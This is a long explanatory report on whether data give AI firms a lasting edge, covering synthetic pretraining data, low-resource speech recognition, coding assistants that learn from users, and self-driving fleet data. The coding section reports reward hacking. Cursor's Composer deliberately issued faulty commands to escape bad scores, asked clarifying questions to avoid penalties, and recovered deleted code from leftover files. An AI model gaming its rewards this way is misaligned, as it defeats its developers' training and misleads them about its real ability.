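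They also worked out why in a simple linear model. If new data replace old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations give ten times the error of the first. If data accumulate, generation i adds at most 1/i² as much, because its data are diluted by everything before them. The total is then at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" shows that in linear regression, when each model trains on the original data plus the output of all earlier models, error is at most about 1.55 times the first model's after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65 times. In image models trained on accumulated data, error still rose slowly, and generated faces lost details such as glasses.

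Rephrasing web pages for pretraining is less prone to collapse than either experiment, since each output starts from a real page and the cycle runs only once. Kang and colleagues tested an earlier finding that even 1% generated text could cause collapse. They saw no such damage from a single round of rephrased text, though generated textbook-style text did show some of the predicted harm. Mixing in original pages still helps, as Niklaus and colleagues' models scored 12.3 when trained on rephrased tutorials alone and 14.3 when the tutorials were mixed with web text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) similarly concludes that collapse is inevitable without real data and avoidable with enough of it.

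The web now contains a lot of machine-written text, and a firm that crawled it before 2023 has cleaner data than a newcomer crawling it today. But Common Crawl's old archives are public, so the firm's advantage is limited to pages Common Crawl missed.

### What generation costs

Phi-1 depended on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for training text, and most closed models now come with terms that forbid using their output to build a competitor. Developers can avoid this restriction by rephrasing existing text instead, because small open-weight models do that well. Niklaus and colleagues tested generators from 135 million to 27 billion parameters and found almost no benefit beyond 1 billion. Kang and colleagues preferred an 8-billion-parameter generator to a 3-billion-parameter one but gained nothing from using one with 70 billion.

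A model that writes neater text may even produce worse training data. Qwen 3 followed Niklaus and colleagues' instructions perfectly in one sample, but in a larger one it opened 7,619 of 10,000 maths problems in the same way. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, often left its solutions unfinished but varied them much more, and the models trained on its text scored higher.

The team used SmolLM2 to produce FinePhrase, a free dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 hours of processor time on the H100, a common Nvidia chip for AI. That is about 30,000 hours per trillion tokens. An earlier project, REWIRE, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and needed about 880,000 hours per trillion. The table compares the cost of renting processors with the cost of buying output at the July 2026 prices of two open-weight models. The assumed rent is $2 an hour, close to what the NanoGPT Slowrun's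 $12 run implies.

| Generator | Cost per trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B on rented processors | $60,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B on rented processors | $1.8 million |
| GLM-5.2, at $4.40 per million output tokens | $4.4 million |
| Kimi K3, at $15 per million output tokens | $15 million |

The last two rows exclude the charge for reading the source pages. A startup could easily afford the first row, which is a thousandth of what Google pays Reddit each year. For a very small model, though, generating the text would cost more than training on it. Phi-1's figures imply that training a model of its size on a trillion tokens would take about 15,000 processor-hours on older, slower hardware. For a 70-billion-parameter model, generation would add perhaps a tenth to the training bill. Many entrants need not pay for generation at all, since they can download FinePhrase or Nvidia's much larger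 Nemotron-CC.

### What the generator cannot supply

Neither rephrasing a text nor training on it repeatedly can supply a fact, such as a pump's operating pressure, that is missing from both the text and the model rephrasing it. That model may also make one up. Gunasekar and colleagues noticed a high error rate in the textbooks GPT-3.5 generated, but phi-1 still learned to code from them. Wrong code in an exercise may do little harm if the general pattern is right, but a wrong pressure leaves the model nothing correct to learn.

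*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports an argument by Jarvis and colleagues that languages with little text may suffer collapse earlier and more severely, because generators cover them worst. In these languages, an entrant may do better to repeat the real text, mixed with plenty of other text, than to train on generated text. Sedova and colleagues found that such repetition worked for Swahili as well as German.

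Usage data are even harder to imitate. A model can generate a customer's complaint, but its output can't show how many customers made that complaint last week.

### Do synthetic data weaken incumbents?

In *Synthetic Data: Legal Implications of the Data-Generation Revolution* (2024), the legal scholars Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey argue that synthetic data will reduce the advantage of firms with large datasets. An entrant that lacks users can generate some of the data it would have collected from them, or enlarge a dataset that is too small to be useful. The first firm in a market then has less of a head start, and firms have less reason to merge just to pool their data. Some rules that force incumbents to share data might also become unnecessary. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes summarise this argument and dispute parts of it in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026).

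Cofone and colleagues accept that synthetic data can work where the rules that produce the data are public and complete. Software can play endless games of Go against itself, for example. Elsewhere, they argue, synthetic data are only as good as the assumptions behind them. Three data points could lie on a line, a parabola or a triangle, and whoever generates a fourth has to assume one of those shapes.

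The startup with ten thousand invoices could write software that generates a million more, with the right answers attached because the software chose the numbers. That would help with layouts the startup has already seen. But the startup would have to guess how often a plumber writes the total by hand in the margin, while the incumbent can count this in its million real invoices.

The incumbent can use the same software, as it can any method for getting more out of limited data. It also has more examples of rare cases to generate from, so its synthetic data will usually be better. Cofone and colleagues add that real records of rare cases may become more valuable if training on too much generated text causes model collapse. They say a smaller firm could catch up where extra real data bring diminishing returns, but expect this to be rare.

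Small developers can use models to rephrase public pages for pretraining about as well as anyone, and the experiments suggest that they gain a lot from it. But general text was never what they lacked most, and the largest developers rephrase it too.

Cofone and colleagues point out that firms often buy each other to get a different kind of data, as when Google bought the advertising company DoubleClick. A firm can't generate a kind of data it has never held unless it understands what produces that data. The same problem applies to the search records that Google must now share in Europe. A model could write millions of plausible searches, but a rival search engine needs records of which page people chose.

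## Speech recognition for languages with few recordings

Generated data can do little for a language that the generator handles poorly, which is the case for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Even Meta, in one of the widest searches so far, gathered transcribed speech for only about 1,700 of them, and a third of those had less than ten hours. Since 2020, researchers have used transfer learning to build speech recognisers, programs that turn speech into text, for many of these languages.

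A recogniser trained from scratch has to learn from transcribed recordings both what speech sounds like across voices, accents and microphones and how one language spells those sounds. This used to take thousands of hours of recordings. Small languages rarely have that many, because transcribing is slow and fluent speakers may seldom write the language. When Meta paid people to record and transcribe small languages, some transcripts were written by hand and later typed up by someone else.

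### Word error rate

Researchers usually measure a recogniser by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If somebody says "the nurse will come on Tuesday" and the recogniser writes "the nurse well come Tuesday", one word is wrong and one is missing out of six, so the word error rate is 33%. The character error rate counts letters and spaces in the same way. Here four of 30 are wrong or missing, which gives 13%. The character error rate is usually much lower because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong. It also suits comparisons between languages, which differ in what they write as one word.

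### How transfer learning works on speech

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) described a method that begins with untranscribed recordings. Meta still uses the method.

The model cuts each recording into snippets of 25 milliseconds. Training hides about half of them, in stretches that average 0.3 seconds, and the model has to pick each hidden snippet out of 101 candidates. One is the real snippet, in compressed form, and the other 100 come from elsewhere in the same recording. The loss is

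loss = −ln( e^(s₀) / (e^(s₀) + e^(s₁) + … + e^(s₁₀₀)) )

Here s₀ measures how closely the model's prediction matches the real snippet, and s₁ to s₁₀₀ measure how closely it matches the wrong ones. Random guessing would pick the real snippet 1% of the time and give a loss of about 4.6. One small version of the model picked it 62% of the time in training.

To choose the right sound for a gap in a recording, a model has to learn regularities of speech, such as which sound probably completes "brea_fast". Recognising the speaker's voice doesn't help much, because all the candidate sounds come from the same speaker.

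The next step is to pretrain on many languages together, since languages share many sounds. A developer has to keep the languages with the most audio from dominating the training data. Meta does this by sampling each language in proportion to the square root of its hours of audio, so a language with 100 times as much audio as another supplies only ten times as many training examples.

The developer then fine-tunes the model on the small transcribed set. This involves adding an output layer that predicts a letter or a blank for each snippet of audio. A simple rule merges repeated letters and then drops the blanks, so "c c _ a a t" becomes "cat". The model can already tell many sounds apart, so it mostly has to learn which letters go with them. A separate language model trained on text can help choose between spellings that sound alike.

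### Ten minutes of English

Baevski and colleagues pretrained a model on 53,200 hours of audiobooks without transcripts, then fine-tuned it on small amounts of transcribed English. The smallest set had 48 recordings totaling ten minutes. The last row shows a model of the same design without pretraining.

| Transcribed speech | Word error, clean recordings | Word error, harder recordings | Clean recordings, no language model |
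|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.8% | 8.2% | 40.2% |
| 1 hour | 2.9% | 5.8% | 17.2% |
| 100 hours | 2.0% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| 960 hours, no pretraining | 2.1% | 4.6% | 3.0% |

With a language model, a pretrained recogniser given 100 hours of transcribed speech did slightly better than one given 960 hours without pretraining. The result for ten minutes depended heavily on the language model, which had learned from a large collection of English text. Without it, the recogniser got two words in five wrong. A language with ten minutes of transcribed speech is also unlikely to have 53,200 hours of audiobooks for pretraining, so the benefits of pretraining would have to carry over from other languages.

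### Whisper and Omnilingual ASR

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained Whisper directly on web audio that already had transcripts, many of them imperfect. The training data came to 680,000 hours, according to the survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025). A later version, large-v3, was trained on about 5 million hours.

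Whisper covers 99 languages but does badly on those that were scarce in its training data. *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026) reports word error rates above 100% before fine-tuning, which is possible because added words count as errors. Whisper often wrote the Pashto in Arabic, Dari or Urdu script.

In *Omnilingual ASR* (November 2025), Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues at Meta pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, then trained them on transcribed speech in more than 1,600 languages. Meta commissioned recordings for 348 of these languages, aiming for ten speakers in each who would talk for an hour apiece about everyday questions.

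The largest model had an average character error rate of 3% on the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech, and 18% on the 546 with less than ten hours. The error rate was below 10% for about a third of the second group.

Keren and colleagues also compared models trained with and without the new recordings. On languages that only these recordings covered, the character error rate was 47% without them and 23% with them. So pretraining didn't remove the need for local data, but about ten hours of recordings per language roughly halved the error rate.

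One version of the model can attempt a new language without further training if the user supplies a few recordings with transcripts. On 32 languages excluded from training, it had a character error rate of 14% when given ten such examples, compared with 26% for the best model without examples.

### An independent test on 50 languages

Developers' tests of their own models may overstate how well the models perform, so an outside comparison is useful. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, Zolkepli (2026) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models on 50 small languages for Scicom, a Malaysian call-centre company. Each language had an average of 98 minutes of transcribed speech.

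Meta's 7-billion-parameter Omnilingual model had the best result, with a character error rate of 9.5% and a word error rate of 35.2%. Zolkepli calls output of this quality "a draft to correct, not a transcript". Such a draft would save a linguist a lot of typing, but few people would want it as live captions.

To check that the models were drawing on their pretraining, Zolkepli trained several of the same designs from random parameters on the same recordings. These versions ended 60 to 77 percentage points worse. Better settings would have narrowed the gap somewhat, but not closed it.

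Before fine-tuning, the models often failed completely. Whisper transcribed a Bible reading in Khasi, a language of north-eastern India, as a Malay sentence thanking people for watching, like those at the end of many web videos. After fine-tuning, it got fewer than 2% of the characters in that clip wrong.

The first few minutes of speech helped most. One version of Whisper began with a character error rate of 55%, which fell to 32% with under three minutes of speech per language, 14% with 98 minutes and 13% with about five and a half hours. New recordings helped more than extra passes over old ones. With the total number of clips processed held constant, training on ten times as many different clips lowered this model's error by 7 points.

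The test used only 25 clips per language, mostly from the same collections as the training clips. When Zolkepli tested the models in four of the languages on recordings from other sources, the typical model kept 79% of its improvement. Fine-tuning also made the models worse at languages they could already transcribe. Character error in English, Spanish, French and German typically rose by 5.7 points.

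### What small teams have built

A community project in Peru produced one of the best results. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) describes how the team collected recordings on subjects that mattered to speakers and used them to fine-tune XLS-R, an earlier multilingual model from Meta. On those subjects, the recogniser's word error rate was 2.1% for scripted speech and 3.2% for spontaneous speech. Meta's Omnilingual models did better on other kinds of recordings.

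Scicom also built a recogniser for its own business by fine-tuning Whisper large-v3 on 60 hours of private call-centre recordings, mostly in Malay and English. On a public Malay test, the character error rate fell from 8.9% to 6.0% and the word error rate from 14.9% to 13.3%. When Scicom fine-tuned a smaller Whisper model, two hours of calls improved results on the public test as much as all 60 did, but recognition of the company's own calls kept improving with more recordings. The private collection therefore gave Scicom an advantage mainly in transcribing its own customers' calls.

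*Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa* (2026) used 32 minutes of recordings in an Amazonian language, mostly single words and short phrases, and the resulting model got 37.5% of words wrong. *BaltiVoice* (2026), a project for the Balti language of northern Pakistan, concludes from earlier work that 15 to 20 hours of recordings gives usable but imperfect transcription.

The table also includes some of Keren and colleagues' single-language experiments and one result for Swiss German. The test recordings differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

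| Language | Transcribed speech | Starting model | Word error | Character error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baniwa | 0.54 hours | Whisper | 37.5% | under 8% |
| 50 small languages, average | 1.6 hours | Omnilingual, 7 billion parameters | 35.2% | 9.5% |
| Eloyi (Nigeria) | 7.6 hours | Omnilingual, 1 billion | not given | 29.7% |
| Upper Sorbian (Germany) | 9.1 hours | Omnilingual, 1 billion | not given | 2.2% |
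| Puno Quechua (Peru) | 9.9 hours | Omnilingual, 1 billion | not given | 1.6% |
| Malay, trained on phone calls | 60 hours | Whisper large-v3 | 13.3% | 6.0% |
| Swiss German | over 900 hours | Whisper | 18% | not given |

### Where transfer fails

The Eloyi and Upper Sorbian systems started from the same model and used similar amounts of transcribed speech, but the error rate for Eloyi was more than 13 times as high. In Zolkepli's test, every model had a character error rate of at least 37% on Tibetan, even though Whisper nominally supports the language.

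The evidence is mixed on whether having a well-recorded relative explains why results differ between languages. The Pashto paper mentions a project in which training first on Tamil lowered word error on Malasar, a small related Indian language, by 4.5 points. But Zolkepli found that after fine-tuning, it made little difference whether the model had already been trained on a related language.

The kind of recordings seems to matter more than their number. In Zolkepli's results, languages with many speakers and short clips had error rates about 7 points higher than languages with few speakers and long clips, while the number of clips had almost no relation to the error. Some recordings may also be labeled with the wrong language. Meta had a second contractor check samples from 206 languages and found mistaken language codes in 20 of them, with Arabic and Fula languages especially hard to label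 correctly. A developer with ten hours of recordings may therefore gain more from checking them than from looking for another ten hours.

Results for Swiss German suggest that similarity to a large language does not guarantee accurate speech recognition. *WARDEN* (2026), a university group's paper based on six hours of recordings of Wardaman, an endangered Australian language, cites a study in which fine-tuning on more than 900 hours of Swiss German lowered the word error rate only from 45% to 18%.

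### Who pays for the pretraining

These teams needed few recordings because a large company had already collected millions of hours of audio and released the trained weights. Fine-tuning costs little by comparison. Keren and colleagues adapted their smallest model to a language in one hour on 32 processors, which would cost about $64 at $2 per processor-hour. *Easper* (2026) gives linguists a way to fine-tune Whisper or XLS-R on free cloud computing and run the resulting model on a laptop without an internet connection. Compute becomes a problem mainly when a language has plenty of data. *Whispering Wisely* (2026) studies how to choose part of a 3,300-hour Hebrew dataset, because fine-tuning on all of it is too expensive for most laboratories.

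What a small team can build therefore depends on whether large firms release their models. Google pretrained its Universal Speech Model on about 12 million hours of YouTube audio, nearly three times what Meta used, but never released the model, so small teams can't build on it. They have lost little so far, because Meta's largest model does slightly better on a shared test of 102 languages, with 6.2% character error against 6.5%. If Meta had also kept its model private, small teams would have had to rely on weaker ones.

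Licences can also be a barrier. Meta released its earlier multilingual model, MMS, for non-commercial use only. Zolkepli got a character error rate of 11.0% with MMS and 12.0% with an Omnilingual model of the same size, which companies may use commercially. The difference is only one percentage point, but before the Omnilingual release, the models a startup could use commercially were worse.

Meta released the Omnilingual models under Apache 2.0, a permanent licence, so it can stop releasing new models but can't take these back. If it did stop, a small team could keep fine-tuning the 2025 models while large firms' private models improved. The team could instead distil a commercial model, if the owner's terms allowed it.

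Small teams could also pretrain a model themselves. *Efficient ASR for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a 300-million-parameter model pretrained on 3,000 hours of untranscribed speech, chosen to suit the target languages. It did better on those languages than a model of the same size pretrained on 65,000 hours of English. A university or a broadcaster with an archive could assemble that much speech, at least for languages with enough related recordings.

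Public collections make it easier to build speech recognition for languages with few recordings, although they depend on donors. Meta helped fund the expansion of Common Voice, Mozilla's volunteer recording project, to more than 300 languages, and the Gates Foundation supports a project that aims to record tens of thousands of hours of speech in African languages.

Released weights also give an entrant little protection against other entrants, since any competitor can download the same model. A company selling Quechua transcription would have to rely on its own recordings, its knowledge of the language and its relations with speakers. The recordings could still be a real advantage, because even ten hours of good audio are hard to get in a language with few speakers, but a determined rival could collect as much.

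## Coding assistants that learn from their users

A coding assistant, a program that helps programmers write and edit software, produces new training data whenever somebody uses it, whereas a team that fine-tunes a speech recogniser for a small language usually collects its recordings once. If data network effects exist in today's AI products, they should appear in coding assistants, because programmers use these tools all day and correct their mistakes. The best-documented case is Cursor, a code editor from the startup Anysphere, which had a large flow of user data before it had strong models of its own.

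### From keystrokes to rewards

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the edit or keeps typing to ignore it. In September 2025 Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

Cursor trains Tab by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, gets a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

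0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gets -0.15, so the model learns not to show the second. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

Tab's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned which suggestions to withhold. This reduces interruptions for programmers, but it doesn't show that the model got better at writing code.

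The method also needs fresh data. It assumes that the suggestions came from the model being trained, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and record how users respond. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. An entrant would need a product in daily use to copy this, since a purchased archive of old clicks would not be enough.

### A borrowed base model

Coding agents take an instruction in plain language, read the project, change several files and run the tests. Cursor's own models for this work are called Composer. Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters. According to i-SCOOP, Cursor later acknowledged that it should have mentioned the base model more clearly from the start.

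The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor adapted Kimi. The team first continued the model's pretraining, mostly on code. It then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks, in which the model worked on a copy of a software project with the same tools as Cursor's customers. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and well built.

The table compares the result with Kimi and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Scores in brackets come from the models' own developers, and the others come from Cursor's tests.

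| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual (bug fixes) | Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, a private test that Cursor made from its engineers' sessions. Its tasks are probably more realistic than public ones, with a median of 181 changed lines against 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests. But nobody outside Cursor can rerun it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beat Moonshot's score for Kimi by less than a point. Private tests can also leak into training data. In July 2026, Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that a snapshot of its own code had accidentally entered the model's training data, and it left out the model's CursorBench result.

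Outside tests support the claim that Cursor became competitive. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings in tests by the company Artificial Analysis. It cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

An entrant without a pretrained model could therefore get close to the leaders in one field. Customers' reactions contributed little to this, though, because Composer 2's main training used simulated tasks. Cursor used its knowledge of its users less directly, to choose a mixture of tasks that matched their most common requests.

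### Learning from customers' reactions

Cursor also tried learning from live agent sessions, with Composer 1.5. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a simulation can reproduce a computer fairly well but not the person directing it. So Cursor releases a model, collects billions of tokens of its exchanges with users, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it again. The cycle takes about five hours.

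Cursor compared versions of its agent by randomly dividing traffic between them. Code that the agent wrote stayed in the project 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%. Only Cursor can confirm these figures, and it has not said how many cycles they took. These relative changes are small if they took months of cycles, but they could add up to a lot if they took a week.

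Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the agent issued a faulty command, so Composer learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor caught both problems and changed the rewards, but more users would not have prevented either problem.

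This kind of learning probably favours large firms. Jackson and colleagues found that the signal is noisy and that training needs large batches to make any progress. A startup with a thousandth of Cursor's traffic could take up to 5,000 hours, or about seven months, to collect a batch of the same size.

### Tencent's Echo and the claim of a moat

Another method may work with a smaller flow of data. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the code-completion model in CodeBuddy, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, on the code programmers ended up with after correcting its suggestions.

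A programmer writing an online shop might start a line that totals an order, and the assistant suggests adding up the prices. The programmer changes this to price times quantity. Tencent's system marks the code just before and after the suggestion, waits until the programmer moves to another file or alters those markers, and saves the code now between them. A language model trims the saved code to the piece the programmer needed at that moment, and further checks remove broken code and passwords. Fine-tuning then teaches the assistant to suggest the corrected line straight away.

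Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's cloud-computing staff accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of their code written by the assistant rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. As with Tab, part of the gain in acceptance may have come from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. That is likely here, since Dong and colleagues trained their model to make no suggestion in some situations.

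They argue that general models are becoming more alike, so the advantage will go to whoever learns best from rare, unpublished problems inside companies. They expect a data network effect to follow and call the ability to learn from such problems "the primary barrier to entry for competitors".

Their experiment doesn't test that loop. The main training set stayed at 50,000 samples while the team improved its methods of extracting and mixing them, so the rise in acceptance did not come from more usage. The experiment also compares successive months, during which other things may have changed. A separate test varied the amount of data from 30,000 to 200,000 samples, and performance kept improving. But it covered only Python and scored how closely the model's output matched reference code, not whether programmers liked it. The range was also less than three doublings, which is too narrow to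 show where the gains level off.

The dataset is small enough that a new entrant could collect one of the same size. CodeBuddy had about 10,000 daily users at Tencent's cloud business, who each made 273 requests a day, so 50,000 samples is under 2% of one day's requests. A startup with 200 equally active users would receive about 55,000 requests a day. Even if only one in a hundred passed the filters, it would have 50,000 samples in about three months.

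A coding assistant can learn from users who do not closely resemble its future customers. Tencent's model learned from the company's own programmers, and when outside programmers used it, their acceptance rate was 37.6%, against 25.0% with the older model. This helps a market leader win new customers, but it also lets an entrant learn from a few willing companies and sell to others.

### What the largest firms hold

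The largest developers collect much more usage data, though they publish little about the amounts. Taboga lists the main holdings. OpenAI has the largest base of consumer subscribers, whose choices between answers help train its models. Anthropic has extensive records from business customers, Google has its web index and YouTube, and Meta has its social networks. Alibaba and Tencent hold comparable collections in China.

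Holding these records does not always give a firm the right to train on them. Since March 2023, OpenAI has promised not to train on data customers send through its API unless they opt in, but it may train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, but the change did not apply to customers on commercial terms. Cursor has offered a privacy mode that keeps a customer's code out of training.

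These policies weaken the advantage where it might matter most. The rare problems that Dong and colleagues value are mostly inside companies, the customers most likely to have contracts that forbid training. An AI firm may still learn from these customers which tasks are common or where its product fails. But Anthropic's large enterprise coding business doesn't automatically give it an equally large training set.

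### Buying users and generating tasks

SpaceX obtained Cursor's records of customer interaction by buying the company, though Taboga writes that such records cannot be purchased. In April 2026 SpaceX said it had the right to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it (Deccan Chronicle, *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race*, 2026). It agreed to the purchase in June and completed it in mid-August (Moon, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, 2026). SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, grew out of Elon Musk's xAI and already had the Grok models. On 30 November Cursor became Grok Build but kept what had made it popular, the agent software around the model (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

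Lee (2026), in *SpaceX acquires Cursor to bolster xAI and court AI developers*, lists valuable code data among SpaceX's gains, along with business customers and a community of developers. Cursor (2026) instead emphasised access to SpaceX's processors in its announcement. Nobody can tell how much of the $60 billion price was for data. The deal shows that a giant firm can buy access to a market's usage data, at a price no small developer could afford.

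Generating tasks is a cheaper way to get training data. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, reports that the company kept Kimi K2.5 as the base model and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. One method begins with a working program and its tests. An agent deletes a feature, such as the ability to cancel a booking, while keeping the rest working. The model being trained must then rebuild the feature, and the feature's tests show whether the model succeeded.

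Generating tasks this way requires no customers, and anyone can download open-source projects that come with tests. Web search is different, because only people can show which page they wanted. The method has weaknesses. Composer 2.5 sometimes recovered deleted code from leftover files instead of writing it. Generated tasks also define success clearly, while real requests are often vague. The median CursorBench request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. User data are therefore likely to be most valuable for teaching a model what people mean and what annoys them.

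### Whether better models bring more users

Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI and Cursor released together in July 2026, is the biggest attempt so far to use Cursor's usage data to improve a model. Its training data included trillions of tokens of interactions between programmers, agents and code, as well as research papers, science problems and difficult tasks built by groups of agents. SpaceXAI published no technical summary at launch, as handyai noted in *Model Drop*. No one has reported a version trained without the Cursor data, so it is unknown how much that data improved the model.

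Results for a later model, Grok 4.7, suggest that usage data are not enough to take the lead. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* credits its improvement to a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7% but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 51.8%. Anthropic also has many coding users, so this comparison can't show that usage data are unimportant.

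Differences in price and availability would make it hard to tell whether better models attract more users. Grok 4.5 cost $6 per million output tokens against $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and Cursor included it in its subscriptions with double the usual allowance for the first week. OpenAI's withdrawal reduced Cursor's direct access to OpenAI's models, while Anthropic kept supplying its own, perhaps because it wanted to keep using SpaceX's computers, according to IDC (2026). If more Cursor customers then chose Grok, it may have been because Grok was cheaper or because they had fewer alternatives.

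Outside counts of Cursor's use are also rough. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, found 376,000 public code changes signed by Cursor in the week to 25 October 2026, 1.8% fewer than the week before. The figure leaves out edits that programmers made in the editor under their own names. One week's change is almost no evidence of whether the product was attracting users, and the longer trend is hard to read because Cursor only began signing its work early in the year.

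Usage could also protect an incumbent model supplier even if its model never improves. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a company that adapts somebody else's model for its customers. As the company learns that model's quirks, adapting models from the same family gets cheaper, and switching to a rival becomes less attractive. Their example is coding assistants, where records of accepted and rejected suggestions help a company tune its product to a particular model. But the supplier's advantage shrinks if that experience carries over to other models. Cursor switched from Kimi K2.5 to a jointly trained Grok within months, and it could keep its logs, tests and agent software.

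Evidence from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, also counts against a strong feedback loop. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of its tokens in January 2025 and 23% in July 2026. Traffic to these models grew nearly fortyfold, which gave the four companies far more use to learn from, but traffic to other models grew faster. However, OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and its figures leave out most people who use an assistant through a subscription.

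Cursor could test whether learning from user reactions helps it keep customers. It would give a random half of new customers a model that learns from those reactions, keep the base model and price the same for both halves, and count how many in each half were still customers six months later. Its published experiments measure only the quality of the code and the tone of the replies.

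## Self-driving cars and the collection of rare events

A company that builds self-driving cars has to learn how people behave on real roads, whereas Cursor can generate programming tasks on its own computers and check the answers with tests. The events that self-driving software most needs to learn about are also rare. Tesla collects driving data from millions of customers' cars with cheap sensors, while Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, collects it from a few thousand of its own cars with expensive ones.

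### What a car records

A driving record combines what the car's sensors detected with what the driver did. Cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses, gives the shape and position of nearby objects. Radar measures their speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The car also logs the driver's steering, braking and acceleration.

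Developers often use these records to train a model by imitation. The model gets a few seconds of a scene and learns to predict what the driver did next. If a cyclist wobbles and the driver slows down and moves over, the model learns to do the same around wobbling cyclists.

Most driving records show a car going straight ahead or waiting at a light, and a model soon learns all it can from those. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that an imitation model's gains in simulated driving approached a plateau after it had trained on about 20,000 recorded scenes. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also found that extra data did not keep improving a model's driving in a simulator, where its mistakes affected what happened next. Further improvement has to come mostly from rare events, as it does from rare queries in web search.

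### How many miles it takes

If a mattress falls off a lorry in front of a car once per million miles, a developer who wants 100 examples needs about 100 million miles of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take two years to cover that distance. Five million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year cover 137 million miles a day, so they would take about 18 hours. For an event a hundred times rarer, the small fleet would need 200 years and the large one 73 days.

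The table applies the same rate to real fleets. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. It had covered 13 billion miles by 3 August 2026, according to *Tesla FSD Hits 13 Billion Miles as User Base Reaches 1.5 Million*, a blog post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. Tesla puts its American fleet at over three million cars, which drive more than 30 billion miles a year. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

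| Driving | Miles | Expected sightings of a once-per-million-miles event |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's 2025 study of driving data | 5.6 million | 6 |
| Waymo cars without a driver, to June 2026 | 271 million | 271 |
| Tesla cars using FSD, to August 2026 | 13 billion | 13,000 |
| All Tesla cars in the United States, one year | 30 billion | 30,000 |

The last column counts chances to record an event, not clips that a company holds. The events a company can record also depend on where its cars drive. Tesla has cars in every American state, so it will record snowstorms and gravel roads that a taxi fleet in Phoenix would never encounter.

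### Choosing the clips

A car's cameras produce far more video than it can upload, so onboard software has to pick out the useful moments. In a 2021 talk Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described 221 triggers that made cars save a clip. One fired when the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on while speeding up, a sign that the model had probably made an error. More recently Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, said the company trains on more than 1,000 lifetimes of driving and extracts the unusual cases, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*.

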